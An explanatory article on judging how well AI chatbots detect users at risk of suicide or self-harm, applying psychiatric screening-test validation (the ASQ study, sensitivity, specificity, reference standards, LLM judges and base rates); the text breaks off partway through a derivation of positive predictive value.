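# Validating language models' detection of users at risk by the methods used for psychiatric screening tests

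## What is a validated screening test, and how does a chatbot detect risk?

A screening test is a short procedure that health workers use on many people, most of them well, to pick out the few who need a fuller examination. In psychiatry it is usually a questionnaire. Before clinicians rely on it, researchers validate it by trying it on a group of people, using a more accurate method to find out which of them have the problem, and counting how often the test was right.

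General-purpose AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now do a similar job, looking for signs that a user may be suicidal, self-harming, psychotic or otherwise in danger. They may then show a crisis hotline, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or alert a person the user has chosen. The part of the product that makes this judgement is called its risk detector, and a positive result is called a flag. A detector can miss people who are in danger, and it can flag people who are not, such as someone writing a crime novel. Psychiatry has long had ways to measure both errors, and most of them also work for software.

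### Screening and diagnosis

A diagnosis identifies a particular person's condition, and a clinician normally makes it after a long interview. Screening only sorts people into those who should have that interview and those who probably do not need it. NovoPsych's *Ask Suicide Screening Questionnaire (asQ)*, a guide for clinicians to one suicide-risk screener, states that a positive result means the person needs further assessment and is not a diagnosis. Because everyone who screens positive is assessed further, a screening test can wrongly flag a fair number of healthy people and still be useful. Missing someone is harder to correct, since nobody reassesses a person who screened negative.

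Two instruments come up constantly in this field. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) covers nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more conventionally counts as positive. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale uses structured questions to grade suicidal thoughts and behaviour by severity. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, singles it out among the validated tools because it gives clinicians common terms for describing how serious a risk is.

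### How researchers validate a test

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) are a good worked example because the original study is small enough to follow in full. In *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012) set out to develop a test that emergency department staff without psychiatric training could give to young patients in under two minutes. They narrowed 17 candidate questions to four. Staff ask whether the patient has felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, has wished to be dead, has had thoughts of killing themselves, or has ever attempted suicide. A yes to any of them is a positive screen.

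Researchers must first decide what the test should find, called its target condition. Suicide deaths are so rare that a study of a few hundred patients would probably include none, so Horowitz and colleagues chose elevated suicide risk at the time of the visit as the target condition for the ASQ. In practice, this meant clinically significant suicidal thoughts. The study can therefore show that the ASQ finds young people who are thinking seriously about suicide, but not that it finds those who will later act.

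The people recruited for the study should resemble the people whom the test will screen. Between September 2008 and January 2011 the team approached 1,170 patients aged 10 to 21 in three urban paediatric emergency departments. Of these, 803 were eligible and 524 completed the study, 344 of them in hospital for a medical or surgical problem and 180 for a psychiatric one. Psychiatric patients made up less than 5% of visits to these departments but a third of the sample, because the team deliberately approached every eligible psychiatric patient and only every other medical one. Otherwise the study would have contained too few patients at risk to measure anything. As a result, the sample as a whole does not represent the patients in a real emergency department. Of the eligible patients, 274 declined, 22 of them because of objections to the nature of the questions and 18 because of psychiatric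 symptoms such as acute distress. Participants and non-participants did not differ significantly in age, sex, ethnicity or reason for the visit, but a few of the patients who most needed screening may well be among those 18.

Everyone in the study then takes both the new test and the reference standard, an independent method whose answer counts as correct. Here the reference standard was the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire (SIQ), a longer form on which young people report how often they have particular suicidal thoughts. Patients counted as at risk if they scored above a set cutoff or answered yes to several of its most serious items. Patients who said no to every ASQ question also filled in the SIQ. This matters because the study could not otherwise have counted the at-risk patients the ASQ missed.

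The results of the screening test and of the measure it is checked against should not influence each other. In the strictest design, one person gives the test and another, who does not know the result, conducts a diagnostic interview. Horowitz and colleagues used a less strict design, in which the same research assistants asked each patient the candidate questions and gave the SIQ straight afterwards. A patient who has just said yes to a question about wanting to die is likely to answer consistently a few minutes later. I think there is a deeper problem in any study where both measures depend on what the patient chooses to admit. A teenager who hides suicidal thoughts will hide them on both measures, and the study will record a correct negative.

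Once both results are in, every patient falls into one of four cells.

| | At risk on the SIQ | Not at risk on the SIQ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ positive | 95 | 53 | 148 |
| ASQ negative | 3 | 373 | 376 |
| Total | 98 | 426 | 524 |

The standard measures of accuracy all come from this table. Reading down the columns gives two of them:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the test picks up: 95 of 98, or 96.9%. The other three patients are missed cases, or false negatives.
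- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that the test correctly leaves alone: 373 of 426, or 87.6%. The other 53 are false alarms, or false positives.

The rows of the table show how likely a result is to be correct, which a nurse who has just received one would want to know. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people testing positive who are true cases, here 95 of 148, or 64%. Negative predictive value is the share of people testing negative who are not at risk, here 373 of 376, or 99%. Engineers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", and much of the writing on chatbots uses those terms.

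Horowitz and colleagues chose not to report predictive values for the whole sample because these values depend on the base rate (how common the target condition is among the people tested), and the team had set that rate themselves by recruiting so many psychiatric patients. The PPV was 71% among the psychiatric patients, 47% of whom were at risk, but 39% among the medical patients, 4% of whom were at risk, even though specificity was much better in the medical group (94% against 66%).

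The team designed the ASQ mainly for medical patients, but only 14 of the medical patients tested were at risk. The ASQ identified 13 of them, a sensitivity of 92.9%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to nearly 100%. The overall sensitivity of 97% therefore comes mostly from psychiatric patients, whom staff already had reason to worry about.

Most tests also need a threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive. Lowering it catches more cases but raises more false alarms. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis of 42 studies and 44,503 participants in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 gave the best combined sensitivity and specificity, 85% each, compared with clinicians' interviews. Moving the cutoff by a single point can matter. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures for Depressive Symptoms in Adults with Spinal Cord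 Injury* describes a sample in which raising it from 10 to 11 increased specificity from 80% to 84% without missing any more cases, though the sample had only 14 cases.

Horowitz and colleagues had to decide how many questions to include in the ASQ. A single yes counts as a positive screen, so each extra question gives a patient another chance to report risk. Asking only about past attempts identified 49% of the patients at risk, with a specificity of 94%. Two questions identified 90%, the final four identified 97%, and six identified 98%, but with six the specificity fell to 84%. They stopped at four because the fifth and sixth questions added very little sensitivity relative to the extra false alarms.

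They picked those four questions and measured their accuracy on the same 524 patients, which tends to overstate a test's accuracy, and they acknowledged that they had not tried the ASQ on a new group. Others have since done so. According to *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, a 2020 study of adult medical and surgical patients found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 89%. The original study also lacked evidence about later events, but some now exists. *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* linked young patients' ASQ results to their later emergency visits and to state death records. Where staff screened everyone, patients with a positive result had 6.8 times the rate of later suicide-related visits or suicide, according to *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors*.

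This evidence does not show that the ASQ is valid in every population. In the original study, its sensitivity was significantly lower among Black patients, and nobody had validated it in American Indian and Alaska Native populations when *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* examined its use there. Calling a test "validated" without naming the population and the reference standard leaves out most of the information.

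### How a chatbot product detects risk

A chatbot detects risk from the conversation rather than from answers to a list of questions. A product may examine that conversation in several places.

One is the language model that writes the replies, which companies train to respond differently when a user seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes written guides, which the company calls taxonomies, that set out what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and should not answer. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate answers and adds guidance in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation on its website.

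A chatbot's detection of risk is difficult to validate because the model does not normally report a result, such as a score or an "at risk" label. An evaluator has to infer from the reply whether the model detected the risk, and that inference can be wrong in either direction. A model may detect distress but answer badly, or it may add a hotline number whenever a message mentions death, without detecting any risk. A published score for "appropriate responses" therefore mixes detection with the quality of the reply, and evaluators cannot derive sensitivity or specificity from it without further work.

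A separate classifier is much closer to a questionnaire. It is a model, often a small one, that runs alongside the chatbot and labels text. Anthropic uses one to scan active conversations on Claude's website, and when it flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. Anthropic intends the classifier to flag fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so its target is wider than danger to the user. Counting every banner shown to a novelist as a false alarm would therefore test the classifier against a target Anthropic did not set. OpenAI accepts some false positives in its own detection to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

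A classifier's output can also change which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that a router would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it replies. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company's head of ChatGPT said that the switch happens message by message. But a request judged on its own may look harmless until one knows what the user wrote an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how another model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger to supply this context. ChatGPT keeps these "safety summaries" for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises.

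Human reviewers come last, where a product has them at all. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company sets out the sequence for adults who have named a person to alert:

1. Automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and encourages the user to get in touch with that person directly.
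3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message without any of the conversation in it.

This is, up to a point, screening followed by assessment. But a clinician who assesses a patient after a positive ASQ can ask more questions, whereas OpenAI describes its reviewers as reviewing the conversation, not interviewing the user. The reviewers also see only what the software has flagged. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that a conversation does not go to human review unless the user has first received the notice. Reviewers can therefore rule out false alarms but cannot find the people whom the automated stage missed.

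The parts work together, so the accuracy of one part may differ from that of the whole product. Developers often test the model on its own. Anthropic ran its published suicide and self-harm evaluations without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI ran the equivalent tests for its August 2026 models without system-level safeguards. Such tests are a reasonable way to study a component, but they don't measure how many users in danger the whole product would detect.

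### Where the comparison with a questionnaire breaks down

Patients in the ASQ study agreed to take part and answered direct questions, but a chatbot user has not asked for screening. Direct questions matter because, as Horowitz and colleagues note, patients who come to hospital with physical complaints seldom mention suicidal thoughts unless someone asks. NovoPsych recommends putting the questions to everyone because observation alone usually does not reveal the risk. A detector that only reads what people happen to type relies on observation alone. It also lacks much of what a clinician would look up, above all past suicide attempts and self-harm, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as the most reliable indicators of future risk. A chatbot could also ask direct questions. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* explains that staff follow a yes on the ASQ with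 a fifth question, whether the patient is having thoughts of suicide right now, and Anthropic checks in its longer test conversations whether Claude asks clarifying questions. But a user who came for help with an essay may not answer, and one who fears an involuntary hospital stay may not tell the truth.

A patient takes the ASQ once per visit, while a detector may give a verdict on every message, so it has more chances to err. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation with 100 harmless user messages would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Real errors cluster, because a user who is writing a sad story tends to send several messages of it, so the true figure would lie between 0.1% and 9.5%. Repeated checks also raise sensitivity, because the detector has several chances to catch a person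 in danger, though a flag on the last message may come too late to help. An accuracy figure for a chatbot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts messages, conversations or people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These two figures differ both in their unit and in the signs they include.

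The chatbot also takes part in the conversation it is judging. A printed questionnaire stays the same whatever the patient answers, but a chatbot's reply affects what the user writes next, and therefore the evidence available for detecting risk. A gentle question may bring out a plan the user had not mentioned, while a refusal may end the exchange. Saltz and Leibowicz cite work by Judd and colleagues (2025) on OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model, which became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk. If that holds for other models, some detectors gather less evidence from the users who show the most signs of risk. Tests on fixed transcripts cannot reveal this, because the user's next message is already written. OpenAI now runs some of its tests with simulated users, which are language models that play a person in distress and respond to whatever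 the chatbot says. These tests capture the back-and-forth, but not with a real person.

Finally, the chatbot being tested keeps changing. Researchers who tested the ASQ on adults in 2020 used the questions that Horowitz and colleagues had published in 2012, so their results could add to the earlier ones. Recruitment alone for the ASQ study took 28 months, whereas OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. On OpenAI's self-harm test with simulated users, 96.7% of the June version's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the August models, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no matching rise in bad responses in its live experiments and said that it would look into the discrepancy. These scores grade replies, so they do not show whether detection itself got worse, but they do show that a result for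 one version can't be assumed to hold for the next, even when the next is more capable in other respects. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the following model gave safer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from context.

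## What counts as a user at risk, and who decides?

Horowitz and colleagues had to choose a target condition before they could count the cases that the ASQ missed, and they chose clinically significant suicidal thoughts at the time of the visit. Studies of chatbots often skip this step and report how well a model detects "suicide risk" without saying whether that means something in the text, something about the person who typed it, or something the person did afterwards. A detector can do well on one of these and badly on another.

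### Text, present state and later behaviour

The target condition may be the presence of signs of risk in a conversation, such as a stated wish to die. It is then a property of the text, and the natural reference standard is a set of labels from clinicians who read the same text without seeing the detector's output.

Researchers may instead want to know whether the user is suicidal, depressed or psychotic at the time of the conversation. They cannot establish this from the transcript, because they are testing whether the detector interpreted that transcript correctly. The reference standard has to be a structured interview with the user, or a validated questionnaire the user completes, at about the same date. If researchers want to know whether the user later attempts or dies by suicide, they need follow-up data, such as records of hospital visits and death registers.

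Suppose three women have the same conversation with a chatbot, word for word. Each asks for help with a letter to her sister and says she has been a burden on the family this year. The chatbot asks whether she is thinking about suicide, and she says she isn't, it has just been a bad month. A clinician who reads the transcript finds no suicidal thoughts in it.

| | Clinician's label of the text | Interview the next day | Records for the next year |
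|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has had a bad month | Not a case | Not a case | Not a case |
| Beth tells the interviewer that she thinks about suicide every day | Not a case | Case | Not a case |
| Carla tells the interviewer what she told the chatbot | Not a case | Not a case | Case (suicide attempt) |

A detector that raises no flag is right about all three women if the target is the text. It misses Beth if the target is her present state, and Carla if the target is later behaviour. A better model could not tell the women apart, because their transcripts are identical. Conversely, a novelist who pastes in a character's suicide note without explaining it counts as at risk if the target is the text, but not if the target is present state or later behaviour.

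Carla's row doesn't show whether her interview was wrong. She may have hidden her thoughts from the interviewer, or she may have answered truthfully and become suicidal months later. In the column *Chatbot Safety*, Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. An essay from Speaking of Suicide (2025) gives some of their reasons: shame, fear that the police will take them to hospital against their will, and, for some, not wanting anyone to stop them.

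Follow-up records avoid the problem of denial, but they leave out people like Beth, who was in danger and did not act. Suicide is also so rare that most studies record too few deaths to analyze, and even a good predictor raises mostly false alarms. If a flag leads to help that prevents an attempt, the flag looks like a false alarm in the records.

### What studies have used

Much of the research on language models and suicide risk uses labels of text, even where the name of the standard suggests otherwise. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on 1,011 chats from krisenchat, a German crisis line for young people, and tested on another 337. Three trained raters read the chats and sorted them into categories from the Columbia scale, which clinicians normally fill in by questioning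 a patient. The classifier therefore learned what the raters saw in the text. The team also left out sessions too short to judge, which removed many of the conversations with too little information about the person.

Tests with simulated users also cannot check the text against a real person's state. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, point out that human testers who play patients are not really affected by the conversation, so no real harm can result from it. Their own simulated patients have a numerical level of hopelessness that the software updates during the conversation, so an evaluator knows each patient's "true" state exactly. But the simulation cannot show whether real people with that much hopelessness write that way.

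Even with real conversations, someone must still decide which users are at risk. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, used an LLM judge (a language model that labels conversations) to decide whether to flag each one for suicide or self-harm risk. The judge's instructions warn that false positives do serious harm and that a user who denies being at risk may still be at risk. The resulting label combines a guess about the user's state with a view about the harm of being wrong. That is reasonable for a safety system, but using the label as a reference standard makes a detector's measured accuracy depend on someone's opinion of that harm.

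A few teams have compared a model's reading of what people wrote or said with a questionnaire or interview given to the same people. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also completed the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. On the PHQ-8, 195 people scored 10 or more, the cutoff used. The best model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.59. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At its default threshold, the model flagged 49% of the people who scored 10 or more, and 34% of its flags were correct, compared with about 25% if people had been flagged at random. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this is too weak for screening.

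Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*. They work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and they trained a language model to estimate users' PHQ-9 scores from their first week of conversation. On 422 users held out of training, the AUC was 0.88 at the usual cutoff of 10, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%.

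The gap between the two studies has no single explanation, because they differ in many ways. People use Ash to talk about how they feel, but only 5.7% of the more depressed ChatGPT users' conversations were about mental health. Sehgal and colleagues' best model counted words by category, while Slingshot's was a large language model that processed the whole exchange. Ash users also completed the questionnaire just before the week studied, whereas the ChatGPT participants answered about the previous two weeks and their chat histories could go back many months. The Ash result is encouraging for a mental health app, but it provides little evidence about a general-purpose chatbot that people mostly ask about other things.

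Questionnaire scores can also be wrong. Tieleman and colleagues used a language model to check whether transcripts directly contradicted users' PHQ-9 scores. It found contradictions in 10.1% of transcripts overall and in a third of those from users whose scores indicated minimal symptoms. About 7% of users had given the same answer to every question. Some users probably filled in the form carelessly. Others may have told the chatbot things they would not admit on a form, or the model may have misread their transcripts.

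In *Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection*, Lei, Cui and colleagues (2026) judged suicide risk by the strongest standard of this group, a structured diagnostic interview. They recorded 1,223 adolescents doing short speaking tasks, such as introducing themselves, and tested whether a system built on language models could tell who was at risk. The interview classified 53.4% of the adolescents as at current risk, while a self-report scale, which most of them also completed, classified 40.4% as having suicidal thoughts. The best version of the system was 81% accurate when trained and tested on the interview results and 76% accurate with the self-report scale. The adolescents were speaking into a recorder, not confiding in a chatbot, but the study shows how much the number of cases can depend on the instrument, even among largely the same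 people.

The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* lists two smaller studies with a similar design. One used interviews with 51 people about social anxiety, and the other used 91 people's diaries to detect depression. Such designs are feasible, but none of these studies tested how well a chatbot can detect, from its own conversations, suicidal thoughts that an interviewer would find.

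### How far clinicians agree

Because so much of the evidence depends on clinicians' labels, it matters whether two clinicians would give the same ones. The figure readers are most likely to see comes from OpenAI, whose experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a model's response was desirable. This doesn't measure how often they would agree that a user was at risk. Two psychiatrists may be equally sure that a man is suicidal but disagree about whether the chatbot should have given him a hotline number in its first sentence.

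Percentage agreement also overstates how well raters agree when one answer is much more common than the other. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If each expert had called half of the responses undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and agreement of 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each had called a fifth of them undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and the same percentages would correspond to a kappa of only 0.09 to 0.28.

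Other studies of model responses have found similar or worse agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 responses with a shared, calibrated rubric. Their intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if they had always given the same scores, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health, reports a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic like kappa that can handle several raters) of 0.55 among its three clinicians. They disagreed about when a safety criterion applied at all. One recurring dispute was whether asking a teenager about risk is good practice or introduces a worry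 that was not there. Joint calibration sessions brought the ratings closer but did not end the disagreements.

Labels of what users wrote are closer to what a detector needs, and *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how its labels were made. The team was building a guardrail, software that checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. One of its rules requires the reply to include a crisis number whenever the user's message indicates a crisis. To test the guardrail, two members of the team, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, independently labelled 94 user messages. Their labels matched on every dimension for only 41 messages. For another 52, the team used the more experienced trainee's label, as the two had agreed in advance, and they resolved the last one in a meeting.

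The crisis rule was relevant to 18 of the 94 messages under the senior trainee's labels and to 26 under the other trainee's. The two agreed on 80 of the 94, mostly on messages that neither thought was a crisis. The published totals imply that both marked 15 messages, the senior trainee alone marked 3, and the other alone marked 11. If the other trainee's labels were the reference standard, the senior trainee's sensitivity as a risk detector would be 15 out of 26, or 58%, which would look dangerously low for a chatbot.

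Lyu and colleagues trace the disagreements over this rule in their pilot round to two questions of definition. One was whether harm to oneself includes self-injury without any wish to die. One of the clinicians decided in writing that such self-injury should trigger a crisis number and that disordered eating should not. The decision is sensible, but another clinician could have decided differently, and the same messages from the same people would then have produced a different number of "cases".

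### When a language model supplies the labels

Clinicians are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use an LLM judge to label the conversations. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Each used the same instructions to grade 3,000 chatbot messages from scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching, including whether a crisis was present. Claude marked a crisis as present in 16.2% of the messages, Gemini in 12.0% and GPT in 10.7%. An evaluator who picked Claude would have about 490 cases to test a detector on, and one who picked GPT would have about 320.

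Keeman and Keeman nevertheless describe crisis detection as the one safety measure on which the judges reliably agree, with an alpha of 0.80 and the judges split on only 204 of the 3,000 items. Both descriptions are accurate, because most items plainly contained no crisis and agreement on those raises the overall figure. The published rates imply that roughly 500 items were flagged by at least one judge, so the judges disagreed on about 40% of the flagged items. An evaluator would calculate sensitivity from those items.

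Agreement among judges also doesn't show that they are right. A psychologist who had helped to design the test rated 173 of the items and found a crisis in 12 of them (6.9%). Claude flagged 10 of those 12, plus 15 in which the psychologist had found no crisis. GPT flagged 9 of the 12, plus 5 others. With only 12 cases, these estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 83% sensitivity runs from about 52% to 98%), and one psychologist's ratings are not a firm standard either, as the two trainees' labels show. Still, all three judges flagged more items than the psychologist did.

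Keeman and Keeman say it is safer for the judge to err toward false alarms, because a false alarm means a reviewer has to look again, while a missed crisis may lead to a death. That argument is fair when the judge is used as the screening test. But if the judge's labels are the reference standard, a better detector that correctly leaves those false alarms unflagged will appear to have missed cases.

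A consistent judge can still be wrong. Lyu and colleagues also used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether replies satisfied their rules, and with randomness switched off it gave identical verdicts in three runs. Yet it marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis number as needing one. When the team prompted the same model only to check whether those 55 replies included a recognised crisis number, it found one in 54. Checking the judge's labels against something outside the model exposed this error, which repeated runs could not have done. This is why studies such as *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compare an LLM judge with clinicians before relying on it. The judges in both of these experiments are older or smaller than today's best models. Newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes, but where clinicians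 disagree, even a better model has no agreed answer to match.

### What errors in the reference standard do to the results

When the target condition is rare, even a fairly good reference standard can give poor estimates of a detector's accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users (1%) are truly at risk, and the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be excellent for clinicians reading transcripts. It correctly labels 90 of the 100 users at risk and wrongly labels 99 of the other 9,900 as at risk. A perfect detector would flag all 100 users truly at risk, but these include only 90 of the 189 whom the reference standard labels at risk, so the detector's measured sensitivity would be 48%.

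| | Reference says at risk | Reference says not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Detector does not flag | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detector missed nobody who was at risk, but the reference standard wrongly labelled 99 people as cases. Counting those people as missed gives the detector a sensitivity of only 48% (90 of 189 cases).

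The detector's apparent sensitivity is low almost entirely because of the standard's imperfect specificity. Raising the standard's sensitivity to 100% would lift the detector's apparent sensitivity only to 50%, while raising its specificity to 99.9% would lift it to 90%. The apparent sensitivity of a perfect detector equals the positive predictive value of the reference standard, so it falls as the base rate falls. If 20% of the users were at risk, the same imperfect standard would give the perfect detector an apparent sensitivity of 96%. A weakness in the labels can therefore go unnoticed in a test set with many cases but become severe in ordinary traffic. OpenAI similarly notes of its own estimates that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

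LLM judges could do much worse than the standard in this example. Measured against the psychologist, Claude wrongly flagged 15 of 161 items, a specificity of about 91%. If that figure held in a population with a base rate of 1%, a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of about 8%. The specificity would probably be higher in such a population, because Keeman and Keeman wrote their scenarios to build towards difficult moments, and few judges would flag an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe. But nobody should assume a specificity of 99.9% without measuring it.

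Errors in the standard can also make a bad detector look good. A second detector that reproduced the reference standard's labels exactly, mistakes included, would have a measured sensitivity and specificity of 100%. In reality it would miss 10 of the 100 people at risk, and 99 of its 189 flags would be false. A developer who compared the two detectors on these labels would discard the perfect one. Something similar can happen whenever developers train and test a detector on labels from the same source, or when the judge and the detector are versions of the same model. For example, Keeman and Keeman's own small judge catches 92% of crises, but they measured that against a target they had built largely from the three larger judges' scores. The small model therefore learned its target well, but this result doesn't establish how many real crises it would catch.

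### Ways to improve the standard

The most common remedy is to use several raters and take the majority view. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had four counsellors from a suicide prevention unit rate 100 krisenchat histories for 16 risk factors. They counted a factor as present only if more than half of the raters saw it, so a two-two split counted as absent. To see how much the tie rule matters, suppose that each rater spots a factor that is present 80% of the time and wrongly reports one that is absent 10% of the time, with independent errors. If ties count as absent, the panel detects 82% of the factors that are present and wrongly reports 0.4% of those that are absent. If ties count as present, it detects 97% and wrongly reports 5.2%. For a rare condition the stricter rule is probably better, given how much harm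 false labels do, but a study should state which rule it used and why.

A majority vote cancels random mistakes but not differences in outlook, because adding raters who share the strict view, or the lenient one, just moves the average. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that its three psychiatrists differed consistently, and argues that neither combining ratings nor recruiting more raters would resolve their differences.

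Adjudication sends disputed items to someone else, and there is some evidence that it helps. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* had 108 early-career clinicians rate three simulated psychiatric interviews on 100 items and compared their answers with an expert panel's. In simulated pairs, the clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. Letting a board-certified psychiatrist or a language model settle the disagreement gave more accurate results than choosing one of the two clinicians at random. Accuracy was measured as closeness to the expert panel, which could share the psychiatrist's habits. Letting the more senior rater decide is a weaker method, because that person is one of the two who disagreed. Lyu and colleagues used this method, so their reference standard for 52 of the 94 messages was one trainee's opinion.

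Lyu and colleagues then recalculated every result with the overruled labels. Their LLM judge had missed 2 of the 13 replies that lacked a required crisis number, or 15.4%. Under the other trainee's labels it missed 1 of 18, or 5.6%. No comparison between the judge and the guardrail changed direction, and the team drew no conclusion from the difference in misses because there were so few cases. More studies should do this recalculation, since it takes little extra work and shows which findings hold under a different clinician's labels. The range between the two trainees' results is still not a margin of error around the truth, because both may overlook the same thing.

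The same approach works for the rule on facts that the text leaves undetermined. The guardrail assumes the more cautious value for these, so an unclear crisis signal counts as a crisis. Under that rule it blocked 80 replies to 500 borderline health prompts, and it would have blocked 24 if undetermined facts had counted as absent. Sending every undetermined case to a human would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. Some of that uncertainty probably came from unclear instructions to the model that extracted the facts. Even so, "can't tell" may be the accurate label for many single messages, and raters have to guess in those cases if the reference standard allows only yes or no.

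If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it arithmetically. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

true rate = (labelled rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, the reference standard labelled 1.89% of users as at risk. The formula gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0089 / 0.89, which is the correct 1%. To correct a detector's sensitivity, researchers can apply the formula separately to the users the detector flagged and those it did not. This recovers the perfect detector's 100% if the reference standard's error rates are the same in both groups. In practice they may differ, because judges and detectors tend to mislabel the same conversations.

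*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. When the condition is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can distort the numerator too. If the researchers had estimated the specificity in the example at 98.5% instead of 99%, the formula would have given a true rate of 0.44%, less than half the correct figure. An estimate of 98% would have produced a negative number of people at risk. Measuring a specificity of about 99% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 users or conversations that somebody has confirmed are not cases.

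Latent-class models are designed to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect measures, along with the base rate, without knowing each person's true status. The estimates come from the pattern of agreement among the measures. For a single population, at least three yes-or-no measures are needed. Three measures have eight possible combinations of answers, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers to estimate seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the base rate. Two measures provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

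A latent-class model works if the measures make their mistakes independently once the person's true status is fixed. Three language models trained on much the same text are unlikely to do so. If all three mistake a song lyric for a confession, the latent-class model counts it as a true case and underestimates the accuracy of any measure that disagreed. With only three measures, the independence assumption can't be tested, because fitting the model uses all the information in the data. The model also estimates only what the measures have in common. Three readers of Beth's transcript, human or artificial, would all find nothing, and the model would give a high probability that she was well, so at least one measure has to come from asking her.

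## How many alarms are false when risk is rare?

When few users are at risk, a detector can classify 99% of users correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags, even if the reference standard is perfect. In the ASQ study, most positive screens among medical patients were false alarms because only 4% of those patients were at risk. The share of general-purpose chatbot users whose conversations show clear signs of danger seems to be far below 4%.

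### From sensitivity to predictive value

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gets from sensitivity and specificity to PPV by bringing in the base rate. Suppose a detector checks N people, of whom a share p are truly at risk. Then:

true flags = N × p × sensitivity

false flags = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

PPV is the true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

PPV = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

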